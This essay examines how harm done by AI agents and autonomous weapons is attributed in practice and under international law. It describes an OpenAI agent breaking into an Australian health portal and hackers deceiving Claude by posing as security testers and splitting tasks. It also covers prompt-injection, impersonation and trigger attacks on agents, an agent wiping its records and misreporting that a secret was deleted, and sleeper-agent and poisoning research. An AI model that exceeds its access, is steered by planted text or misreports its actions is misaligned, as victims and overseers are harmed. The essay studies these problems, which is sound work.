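An owner's unprompted report of an intrusion can be strong evidence that it was an error, though delay can easily weaken that evidence. Suppose a suspicious government thinks there is an 80% chance that an intrusion was intended and a 20% chance that it was an error. It expects the owner to report an unnoticed intrusion 2% of the time if it was intended and 50% of the time if it was an error. After an unprompted report, the chance that the intrusion was intended falls to about 14% (0.016 / (0.016 + 0.10)).

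Now suppose the government finds the intrusion first and confronts the owner. Denial has become dangerous, so even a guilty owner might admit owning the agent and claim an accident, say 60% of the time, compared with 90% for an innocent owner. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities of guilt and innocence, 80% and 20%, gives 0.48 and 0.18. The owner makes the same statement in both cases, but here the chance that the act was intended is still about 73%.

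If the victim has a 5% chance each week of noticing an intrusion, a four-week delay in disclosure gives it nearly a one-in-five chance of finding out first. Over twelve weeks, the chance is about 46%. OpenAI was lucky, in a sense, that Services Australia was not watching more closely. Had the agency traced the commands to OpenAI in late August, the company would have had to explain why it had known about the intrusion for two weeks without disclosing it.

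The example makes OpenAI look a little better than it should. Outsiders were already looking into its agents' behaviour after the Hugging Face incident, so staying silent would have been risky even if the company had something to hide. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and says it is spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing old records. These facts support the claim of an error in a different way, because someone who specifically wanted Australian health data would have had little use for so many other intrusions.

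The delay damaged trust in OpenAI more than it damaged the credibility of the company's explanation. Albanese objected to the four weeks OpenAI took to report the breach and to the inbox it chose, but neither is much evidence that someone ordered the break-in, because an embarrassed company might also delay reporting a real accident. Still, after OpenAI had withheld bad news for a month, the Australian government had good reason to want a law that did not leave the timing to the company. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic told parliament they would welcome such a law.

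### The same break-in between rivals

Australia is a treaty ally of the United States and shares intelligence with it, so few people in Canberra would have strongly suspected at first that an American company was stealing medicine statistics for the US government. The two countries did disagree about how to regulate American technology companies. Australia had banned children under 16 from social media, which drew complaints from Washington, and had refused to exempt AI companies from copyright law. But these disputes gave nobody a reason to expect an attack.

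Australia also wanted American AI companies to invest there. A year earlier, the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* had prepared Katy Gallagher, already a senior minister, for a meeting with Kwon about AI projects and investment. By 2026 she was also responsible for Services Australia. Governments routinely seek investment, but doing so gave the Australian government reasons to accept OpenAI's account in public even if some officials privately doubted it. Its public acceptance is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it believed the account.

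Chinese coverage of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how China might have received the claim of an accident if the portal had belonged to its health authorities. According to *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the newspaper of China's science ministry reported that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack. The newspaper relied heavily on the reports by OpenAI and the outside investigators, who had both published Chinese translations. Other Chinese commentators presented the affair as dangerous American AI losing control, and contrasted it with Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model to investigate.

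A rival's state press can accept that an American AI accident was an accident, but the victim in that case was an American company. Beijing lost nothing by believing the story and could use it against the United States as evidence that Americans cannot control their machines. If the agent had taken credentials from a Chinese ministry, officials would have had to explain to their leaders why they believed an American company's account. Some would probably have concluded that the company was covering for an intelligence agency. The unreleased model, the missing safeguards and the late correction about credentials would all have been consistent with that explanation.

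The company's account would have been even less credible if a Chinese laboratory's agent had entered an American health portal. Officials in Washington would probably have asked whether the laboratory was free to tell the truth. Kwon could fly to Sydney and admit to a parliamentary committee that his company had handled things badly, but a Chinese executive who said the same to Congress would be suspected of saying only what his government had approved.

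It also helped that OpenAI is known for training models to answer questions, so it was believable that one had gone too far in answering a question. The same commands from a military cyber unit would have been harder to explain as a mistake, because such units are meant to get into foreign government servers. If the traffic had come from rented machines with no known owner, Australia could not have asked the operator for the model's instructions or questioned an executive. Its analysts would have had only a pre-dawn break-in on a health server and a list of stolen credentials. Most of them would have suspected criminals or a foreign state long before they considered that a model might have been answering a question about skin medicines.

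The incident was easier to forgive because it did little damage. Albanese called it "minor" in terms of personal privacy, and Gallagher asked staff to move the portal's data to a newer and better-protected government site. In 2022, a breach at Medibank, a large private health insurer, exposed personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million people. If OpenAI's agent had copied records on that scale while looking for its answer, the evidence that nobody ordered it to do so would have been almost as strong. But Albanese could not have called the incident minor, and someone would very likely have reported it to the police.

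## An espionage campaign run through Claude, and how a hijacked system is recognised

In September 2025, nine months before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, hackers used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, to break into organisations in several countries. In this case, people had chosen the targets. Anthropic reported the campaign on 13 November and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002.

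### How the operators used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on about 30 targets, including large technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The operators used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write software and run commands. They built a program around it that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of the model.

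Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators lied to it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Each job also looked harmless because the program did not show the wider plan to the copy of Claude doing it. This worked until the attacks had gone on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. He also said the hardest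 part was building the program, which humans did. Humans also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

The human approvals are the best evidence that the break-ins were intended. According to Anthropic, a person had to agree before Claude moved from scanning to breaking in, before it used stolen credentials to go further into a network, and before data left the network. Humans therefore approved the steps that did the harm, even though they didn't type most of the commands. At Hugging Face, many of the agents' assignments could be traced only to another agent. The victims of GTG-1002 could not have seen this difference in their own logs, because the traffic would have moved at machine speed in both cases.

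### The evidence against China

Anthropic's report gives almost no reasons for its high confidence in the attribution. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times story in The Star, pointed out that the report did not name the targets or explain how the company had identified the hackers.

Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

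The working hours are the weakest of these clues, since anyone who wanted to frame China could work Chinese office hours. The choice of targets is better evidence, but other intelligence services would also want files from technology companies and governments. Overlapping infrastructure could be strong evidence if the group shared a private server with earlier hackers, but weaker if it merely rented from the same company, and Anthropic has not said which was the case.

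China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the next day that he was not familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. China's government routinely rejects such accusations, so outsiders can learn very little from the denial. But his complaint about evidence was fair, and many Western security researchers were making it too.

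Critics of Anthropic's report mostly wanted indicators of compromise, technical details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let other organisations check their own networks for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said the report contained none. BleepingComputer wrote in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic had not answered its technical questions. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist who writes as djnn objected that readers could verify very little of the report. The Stack contrasted it with a report published a month earlier by the security firm Volexity, which also described a China-linked group using AI and did include indicators.

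Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. That helps defenders who have agreements to receive them, and some may have been able to test the attribution. It does not help a foreign government decide whether to believe an American company's accusation.

When officials repeat a claim, the public evidence for it can look stronger than it is. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025), in a letter asking Anthropic to testify, described the group as sponsored by the Chinese state and cited Anthropic's report. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, is more careful and calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor. When SC Media examined the claim, no government intelligence agency had publicly corroborated it.

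Some observers found it odd that Chinese spies would use Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a state group would do better to build its own system, because a large American company was likely to catch it. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. But a third country that wanted China blamed would also have reason to use a system on which it was likely to be caught. A more ordinary explanation is that Claude was good at the job. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reached that conclusion about two later Chinese military projects, arguing from the users' Chinese-language prompts and other account evidence that deniability was probably not their main reason for choosing Claude.

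The attribution to China is plausible, and Anthropic may well have enough private evidence to justify its confidence. But the published evidence supports MITRE's wording better than Anthropic's.

### Maker, operator and sponsor

Anthropic made Claude, a group of hackers operated it, and the Chinese state allegedly sponsored the hackers. Proving that Claude carried out an intrusion therefore identifies only its maker. In August 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese hackers had used Claude against telecommunications providers and government databases in Vietnam. If analysts in Hanoi had traced the commands only as far as Claude, they would have identified an American company but not the hackers.

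Later cases show that many kinds of people can misuse the same model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes several of them. One group of users matched Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Other users included a French-speaking activist, suspected affiliates of a criminal gang, and two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise, and for the Russian case it could cite a separate Microsoft investigation.

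The same report weakens one of the oldest clues in cyber attribution, that a skilful attack probably comes from a state. One suspected criminal went from a stolen developer's token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop summarised the company as concluding that AI had removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. GTG-1002 also relied mostly on open-source tools, so it left less of the custom software that analysts often use to recognise a group.

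The link between operator and sponsor can be just as uncertain. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic connected one user to Chinese research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences, but did not say that the army had used Claude. A researcher at a military institute may be following orders, doing contract work or pursuing a private project. The model's logs might contain all of the researcher's requests and still not show whether anyone had assigned the work.

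The three parties can also give different but truthful answers about whether an act was intended. GTG-1002's operators wanted the break-ins, but Anthropic did not and had reason to say that someone had deceived its system. The victim cares most about who commanded the operation, so calling this a hijacking of Claude would be misleading unless the operators' role is stated first.

### Five forms of compromise

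In other cases, an outsider turns a system against the people who are supposed to command it. One method is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and the agent that reads them follows them as orders. A language model receives its orders and the material it reads as one stream of text, so the two are hard to tell apart.

An attacker can also interfere earlier, by slipping bad examples into a model's training data. Poisoned data may make the model worse in general, or it may plant a hidden trigger, such as a word, date or image, that sets off harmful behaviour in a model that otherwise seems normal. Someone with access to the finished model can also plant a trigger by training it a little further.

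A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own machines, without the maker's filters or monitoring. If the copy causes an incident, the owner's system may be blamed even though it did nothing. Finally, an attacker may capture the control link, the radio or network connection that carries the owner's commands, and send his own. Jamming or spoofing a drone's navigation signal is different because it doesn't give the drone new commands.

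| Form of compromise | What trace it leaves | Who could find it | How it could pass for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The planted text, in the agent's log or where the agent read it | The operator, or the company hosting the text | The attacker deletes the text, and the agent seems to have made a bad choice unprompted |
| Poisoned training data | The bad examples, if the maker kept its training data | Usually only the maker | The examples look like ordinary mistakes in the data |
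| Hidden trigger | Changes in the weights, and the trigger itself in the log of the incident | Someone with access to the weights, or who recognises the trigger | It looks like a rare fault that nobody can reproduce |
| Stolen weights | Signs of the theft on the maker's network, but nothing about the later attack in the maker's usage logs | The maker's security staff | The copy looks like one of the maker's own agents that has escaped |
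| Captured control link | Commands in the system's log that the owner's control station never sent | The owner, or a state that recorded the signals | It looks like an operator's mistaken command |

In nearly every row, the system's owner or maker is best placed to find the trace. A victim could find planted text on a public web page or record a false radio command, but could hardly inspect a rival's training data.

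### What "Agents of Chaos" found

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when strangers can talk to someone else's agent. They gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The study reports eleven cases, plus five in which the attack failed or the experiment took an unexpected turn.

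In one case of gradual prompt injection, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways, and on one of them Ash tried to trick other agents into shutting down. After he added a list of banned members, Ash removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. Ash's memory contained only the link, so an investigator would have needed the document's editing history to see who wrote the instructions.

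Another attack more closely resembled the capture of a control link. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the change in their existing channel because his user ID was still the same. But when he opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash accepted him as its owner. He then got Ash to give him administrative access and delete the files that held its memory, settings and records of past conversations, which included much of the evidence an investigator would want.

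Two smaller cases show how easily people mistake a deliberate act for a fault. In one, an owner thought two agents were stuck in an endless conversation, panicked and shut one down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. In the other, an agent called Quinn kept stopping with "an unknown error" when people asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to interference by the Chinese company that provides the model, but Quinn's owner would have seen only a technical failure.

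An agent's own report was not reliable evidence either. A researcher who did not own Ash got it to wipe its email setup to protect a secret. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message in his online mailbox. Shapira and colleagues ask who was at fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers of the agent software or the maker of the model. They don't settle the question. If an agent obeys whoever is most insistent, it is much harder to infer the owner's wishes from the agent's actions.

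The agents did resist some attacks. One refused to send an email with a forged sender's address, and one rejected more than 14 versions of a trick that used fake administrator commands. A researcher also emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both were right not to believe him, but they checked by asking the account he said had been taken over, and an impostor in control of it would also have answered. Governments could make the same mistake if they verified a suspect message over the channel that carried it.

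The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often. The researchers were trying to cause them, they did not record every failed attempt, and the software was new and buggy. A military system should have stronger checks on who can give it orders. Still, most of these attacks needed only ordinary conversation, so their success is worrying even for an early prototype.

### Tests for hidden triggers

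Researchers usually study hidden triggers by planting one and seeing whether others can find or remove it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that only about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of very different sizes, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The trigger made a model produce gibberish, which most operators would take for a malfunction.

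MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) measured activity inside models like Hubinger's. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that did not, its test ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. The test recognises the model's state when the trigger is present, so it is much better suited to monitoring a system in use than to searching a suspect model for an unknown trigger.

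A blind test gives a better idea of what outside investigators might achieve. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues secretly trained a model to pursue an unwanted goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not examine its weights or training data, failed. Foreign investigators would probably have the same limited access. Their task might also be harder, because a general goal can affect many conversations, whereas a trigger may appear in only one.

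Investigators can't test every possible trigger. If a trigger is any sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possibilities, and a laboratory testing a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. Investigators have to look for clues instead, such as unusual activity inside the model or a strange phrase in the log just before the incident.

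### Why a clean inspection doesn't rule out tampering

A search can only rule out the kinds of tampering it would have found. Investigators might think, for example, that there is a 20% chance someone planted a trigger in a vessel's software. If their test finds 80% of triggers and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that probability to about 5% (0.04 / 0.84). If the attacker used an unfamiliar method and the test would catch only 30% of such triggers, a clean result lowers it only to about 15%. The investigators may not know which detection rate applies, because researchers measure these rates on triggers they planted themselves.

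Inspecting the model would also miss a compromise that happened elsewhere. Ash's weights were the same before and after the "constitution" attack, since the harmful instructions were in an outside document. Stealing a copy of a model also leaves the original unchanged. Investigators who receive a model weeks after an incident have to trust that it is the version that was running then.

This uncertainty makes "we were hacked" a convenient excuse. It makes the system's owner a fellow victim and shifts the blame to someone who may never be found. It may also affect the owner's legal position, and a government can use it to accuse a third country it already dislikes. A lack of evidence hardly counts against the claim, because a skilled intruder would have tried to leave none. A navy that admits losing control of an armed vessel looks weak and encourages others to try hijacking its vessels, but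 a government facing retaliation for two dead sailors might gladly accept that.

Others can test an owner's claim that its system was hijacked if they can check the details against records the owner does not control. If the owner says that a planted document misled its agent, the company hosting the document may have the editing history. If the owner blames a false radio command, nearby ships may have recorded the signal. If the owner does not say how or when the attacker reached the system, or which file was altered, others have nothing to check.

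The owner's treatment of its other systems also helps show whether its claim of a hack is sincere. A navy that really believed an intruder had taken over one vessel would be reckless to leave identical vessels at sea with the same software and access keys. It would be expected to recall them, replace the keys and warn anyone else using the software. A recall would make the claim more credible, because a navy that had invented the intruder would lose useful patrols in the middle of a crisis. If the rest of the fleet carries on as before, the victim has good reason to doubt that there was a hack, or at least that the owner believes there was.

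## What international law says when a machine acted

If B accepts that A's vessel fired by mistake, it can still hold A responsible for the two deaths. Under international law, the shot is very probably A's own act, whether or not anyone in A intended it. A's explanation matters more to whether A broke a rule and how B may respond.

The main text is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers that the United Nations set up to write down and develop international law. Governments and courts generally treat its Articles as a statement of customary rules that bind every state, although the Articles are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful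 Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains that these obligations come from outside the Articles. For A's vessel, the main ones are the UN Charter's ban on using force and the law of armed conflict.

### Whose conduct counts as the state's

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including its navy, is an act of the state. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1914 Mexican officers shot Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman, after demanding money from him. Nobody had ordered the killing, but a claims commission later held Mexico responsible because the men had used their position as officers. State A therefore cannot avoid attribution by showing that a fleet commander sent the vessel outside its approved patrol area.

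International law does not normally attribute private conduct to a state. Article 8 makes an exception for people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice has set a strict standard for control. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras. But it did not attribute the contras' violations of the law of war to the United States, because the evidence did not show that the US had effective control of the operations in which the violations occurred.

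Anthropic described the hackers who used Claude as "state-sponsored", a phrase that is unhelpful in law. If the hackers were employees of a Chinese ministry, Article 4 attributes their break-ins to China. If they were contractors, an accuser has to show that China instructed, directed or controlled them, and showing only that China paid them would not be enough.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct by later acknowledging and adopting it as its own. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat them as agents of Iran during the initial seizure, but did once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation and decided to continue it. A government that learned of a company's runaway AI agent and ordered it to continue would be in a similar position.

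### Gaeta's argument about autonomous weapons

Articles 4 and 7 refer to organs, persons and entities, and the software that chose to fire is none of these. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, argues that this makes no difference. Gaeta is replying to the international lawyer Bérénice Boutin, who reads the rules as requiring a causal link between a human act and the breach. Boutin finds that link even when an operator has little chance of aborting an attack, because political and military leaders authorised the weapon and set its limits. But if nobody can intervene after launch, she considers the link too weak and would instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction or control, as Article 8 does with people.

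Gaeta replies that leaders also authorise weapons that nobody can stop, so Boutin has no reason to treat those weapons differently. She also denies that attribution depends on causation. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer whose reports shaped the Articles, reasoned that a state is a legal person with no body of its own, so an act is the state's only because a legal rule makes it so. For Gaeta, it is enough that the people who deployed the weapon were performing a function of the state, and the weapon is their tool, however unpredictable. Otherwise, she warns, states could escape responsibility for unlawful attacks by blaming software that nobody can explain.

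Gaeta has the better argument. Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons", so it fits a machine no better than Article 4 does. It would also give A a defence, because B would have to prove that A controlled an act that A denies controlling. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, choose Article 4 for much the same reason. The dispute is narrower in practice, since Boutin would also hold the state responsible.

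Some duties do seem to depend on a human being aboard. Treaties on rescue at sea require states to make the masters of their ships help people in distress, and lawyers disagree about whether this applies to a ship with no master aboard. If A's vessel had sailed past the supply ship's crew in the water, A could have argued that the duty to rescue did not apply because the vessel had no master, an argument it cannot make about the shot.

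Gaeta attributes unintended strikes to the state that launched the attack "whatever their cause", which is too broad for some hijackings. If C uses false position signals to deceive a vessel that A's navy is still operating, and the vessel fires, the shot is A's act, though A may have an excuse. If C's hackers capture the control link and fire the weapon themselves, the shot no longer looks like the conduct of A's navy, just as a shot from a stolen rifle would not look like the conduct of the rifle's owner.

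### When fault matters

The basic test does not include intention or carelessness. A military drone that enters another state's airspace without permission normally violates that state's sovereignty, even if a faulty compass took it there.

Fault matters when the obligation itself refers to it. Genocide, for example, requires an intent to destroy a group. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions, so anyone judging A has to ask what its navy could have done to avoid the harm.

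It also affects whether A can plead force majeure. Article 23 defines this as an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control that makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. The usual example is a storm that blows a military aircraft over a border. A cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct helped cause the situation, or if it assumed the risk, as a state that tolerates a risk does almost by definition.

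A may have to pay for the material loss it caused even if it has a valid excuse, because Article 27 leaves that question open.

Convicting an individual is much harder. Gaeta argues that whoever launches an attack performs the act that a war-crimes charge requires. But a prosecutor usually also has to prove a guilty state of mind, and if the weapon malfunctioned, there may have been none. She suggests that intent is possible where someone uses a weapon that has already hit the wrong targets. The "responsibility gap" that worries many writers on autonomous weapons is mostly a gap in criminal law, because a state can owe compensation for a killing even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

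### Honest mistake and the flawed underwater vehicles

A's most promising defence is that it made an honest mistake. The International Law Commission did not include mistake in its list of excuses, so A has to base this defence on the law of self-defence. The Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, those words do not cover a state that only thought it was under attack.

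Governments have not always read them that way. After Iran Air 655, the United States suggested that such a mistake might not make it legally responsible, and several other governments seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, who has studied the question, tentatively concludes that an honest and objectively reasonable mistake might excuse a defensive reaction made without time to deliberate.

Legal scholars have tested these ideas on a hypothetical case in which State A keeps a fleet of armed underwater vehicles at sea to fire missiles at anyone who attacks it. Two of State B's warships are passing lawfully through A's territorial waters when the vehicles misidentify them as attackers and sink them. If the UN Charter makes no exception for mistakes, A has violated it. If a reasonable mistake is a defence, A should have to show that it used enough good training data, tested the vehicles in realistic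 conditions and reviewed whether they could comply with the law of armed conflict.

A stricter standard would also require A, before deploying the fleet, to hire hackers to attack it, test it against rival systems and demand very high confidence in its performance. A would probably fail that standard, because these checks should have exposed the fault.

The defence of honest mistake fits a machine badly. The captain of USS Vincennes believed he was facing an F-14, but nobody in A believed anything about B's warships at the moment of firing. A court can examine only the beliefs that designers and commanders held about the vehicles months earlier, when they had plenty of time to deliberate. Suppose they knew that the fleet would misread one passing warship in 10,000. With 2,000 passages a year, that means roughly one unlawful attack every five years. The defence should not cover them, because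 they would have knowingly accepted that rate of sinking innocent ships and would not have been mistaken about the facts.

### The poisoned fleet and the two fleets that met

In another version, B secretly corrupts the data on which A trains its vehicles, and the vehicles then fire at C's naval operations centre and at a C cruise ship with 1,000 passengers. If B does this before A tests the fleet, A probably remains responsible, assuming that reasonable security and testing would have caught the problem. That assumption may be too strong, since careful testing can miss an unfamiliar kind of hidden trigger. If B tampers with the vehicles after the tests, A has a better claim to force majeure, though C can reply that everyone who deploys such weapons knows that rivals will try to hack them.

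B is also responsible. At the least, it interfered unlawfully with A. If B could foresee that the vehicles would fire on others, C can also argue that B used force against C. The Articles have a rule for a state that coerces another into a wrongful act, but it fits this case poorly because A did not know that anyone was interfering. C can claim against both A and B, but cannot recover more in total than it lost.

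In another version, nobody tampers with anything. A's vehicles approach B's vehicles just outside A's territorial waters and use sonar to examine them. B's vehicles jam the sonar. A's vehicles treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles defend themselves against anything that shoots in their direction, so they sink A's vehicles.

Each government can truthfully say that its machines were responding to the other's. The United States does not regard warning shots as a use of force, so A may not have broken the Charter, while B may have had grounds to treat the shots as an attack. Both navies are easier to criticize for how they prepared their fleets. A chose to answer jamming, a minor threat, with gunfire, and neither navy had tested its vehicles against another state's. In 2015 they might have called the encounter unforeseeable, but so many navies now use underwater vehicles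 that this is no longer a good excuse.

### Whether the victim may use force

B may shoot down a missile flying towards its ship, or disable a vessel that is still firing, because the danger is the same whatever A intended. Bombing A's naval base the next morning is much harder to justify.

Lawyers disagree about whether an unintended strike is an "armed attack". In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the International Court of Justice considered American claims that Iran had attacked shipping in the Gulf. It observed that a missile fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at the particular tanker it hit. It also found no proof that whoever laid a mine had specifically intended to harm American ships. A could cite these remarks to argue that an accident is not an armed attack.

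William Taft, then legal adviser to the US State Department, rejected the suggestion that a victim must prove such an intention. He had a point, because if the court's remarks were a general rule, a state could release a weapon that picks its own targets and then deny having aimed it at anyone.

Necessity is a safer basis for restraint. Force in self-defence has to be necessary and proportionate, and if the shot was an accident that is now over, bombing the base protects nobody. B's lawful options therefore depend partly on what A does next. If A calls at once, recalls the other vessels and shares the logs, B will struggle to show that it needed to use force. If identical vessels stay close to B's ships and A offers no explanation, B has a better case for disabling them.

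A broad mistake defence would also protect B. Suppose B reasonably but wrongly believes the accident is the start of a war and bombs the base. Both governments could then plead honest mistake, and neither state would have acted unlawfully even though people on both sides had died. This is a strong reason to keep the defence narrow.

### Private companies and due diligence

On the public evidence, no American official directed or adopted the Medicare break-in, so the act was OpenAI's, not the United States'. The remaining question is whether the United States met its duty of due diligence. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A state that breaches this duty is responsible for its own failure to act, even though someone else committed the harmful act.

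Australia would have had trouble proving what the US government knew. The agent entered the portal in June, but OpenAI did not publicly admit the Hugging Face attack until late July. There is no public sign that the US government knew in June that the company's agents were reaching other people's systems. After July, it could no longer say it was unaware of the general danger, so a victim of a later break-in would have a better claim.

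Governments also disagree about whether due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, concludes that it is. Britain said in 2021 that states had not yet done enough to establish such a rule.

The table shows how the law applies when a system causes harm in another state, assuming that A had no right to use force in self-defence.

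| What happened | Who is responsible | Ground | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's military ordered the act | A | Article 4, or Article 7 if the officer exceeded his orders | To stop, give assurances against repetition where needed, and make full reparation, by restoring what it can, paying compensation and, where these are not enough, apologising |
| A's military system erred | A, unless it has a valid defence | Article 4. Whether an honest mistake is a defence remains disputed | The same as for an ordered act. If A has an excuse, it may still owe compensation |
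| An outsider hijacked A's military system | The outsider's state, if it ordered or controlled the hijacking. A, if an outsider only deceived a system that A still operated, unless force majeure applies | Article 4 for state hackers and Article 8 for private ones. Article 4 for A | Full reparation from the state responsible. A may owe compensation even with an excuse |
| A private company's agent erred | The company, under national law. Its home state only if it directed or adopted the act, or failed in due diligence | Articles 8 and 11, or the state's own failure to act | Whatever national law requires of the company. Reparation from the state only for its own wrongful act |

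### What counts as proof

A victim often has to make its case without the other state's records. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The International Court of Justice accepted that a victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when another state exclusively controls the territory where the harm occurred, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and experts found that its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. Without deciding who had laid them, the court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and held it responsible for failing to warn ships.

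B could argue that A's exclusive control of the vessel's logs should also allow a court to draw inferences more freely. That would extend the ruling, which concerned territory. Another part of the judgment weakens the argument, because the court drew no adverse conclusion when Britain refused to produce some of its naval orders for reasons of secrecy. B would also risk breaking international law if it broke into A's network to copy the logs. The court ruled that Britain violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping the channel without Albania's consent to collect mines as evidence, although the court still used that evidence.

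The United States had more trouble with circumstantial evidence in *Oil Platforms*. It had attacked Iranian platforms in 1987, after a missile hit a tanker, and in 1988, after a mine damaged an American warship. Because it claimed self-defence, it had to prove that Iran had attacked it. The court found the evidence about the missile insufficient. Mines from the same area as the one that hit the warship carried serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, which the court called highly suggestive but not conclusive. The United States still owed Iran nothing, because the court found no breach of the trade treaty under which Iran had sued.

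The court has never set a single standard of proof for such cases. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, calls the standard unsettled but finds that tribunals tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence". In practice, this means a claim must be substantially more likely than not to be true.

In the invented example, after A refused to open its logs, B's analysts would estimate about an 81% chance that the shot was A's own act, whether ordered or mistaken. That might support a claim for compensation if a court rejected the defence of honest mistake. But they would put the chance that the shot was intended at only 39%, far too low to prove that A meant to attack.

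### The risk of retaliating on a wrong attribution

B may take countermeasures that don't involve force. These are temporary breaches of its own obligations to A, such as freezing assets that a treaty protects, and their purpose must be to make A stop or pay. B must first demand that A comply. Except in urgent cases, it must also announce what it plans to do and offer to negotiate. The measures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

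The International Law Commission (2001) warned in its commentary on countermeasures that a state which acts on its own assessment does so "at its own risk". If B froze A's assets and it later turned out that C had fired the weapon, B would owe A reparation, even if B had sincerely believed A was responsible.

The same passage weakens the defence of honest mistake. The International Law Commission saw no difference on this point between countermeasures and the other excuses, including self-defence. Otherwise, B might escape responsibility for mistakenly bombing A's port but have to pay for mistakenly freezing A's bank account, which would be strange.

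B can avoid the problem through retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation, such as recalling its ambassador or ending voluntary aid. Retorsion is often the sensible response while the cause is still in doubt, because B would owe no reparations for it if its first explanation proved wrong.

### The proposal for three levels of attribution

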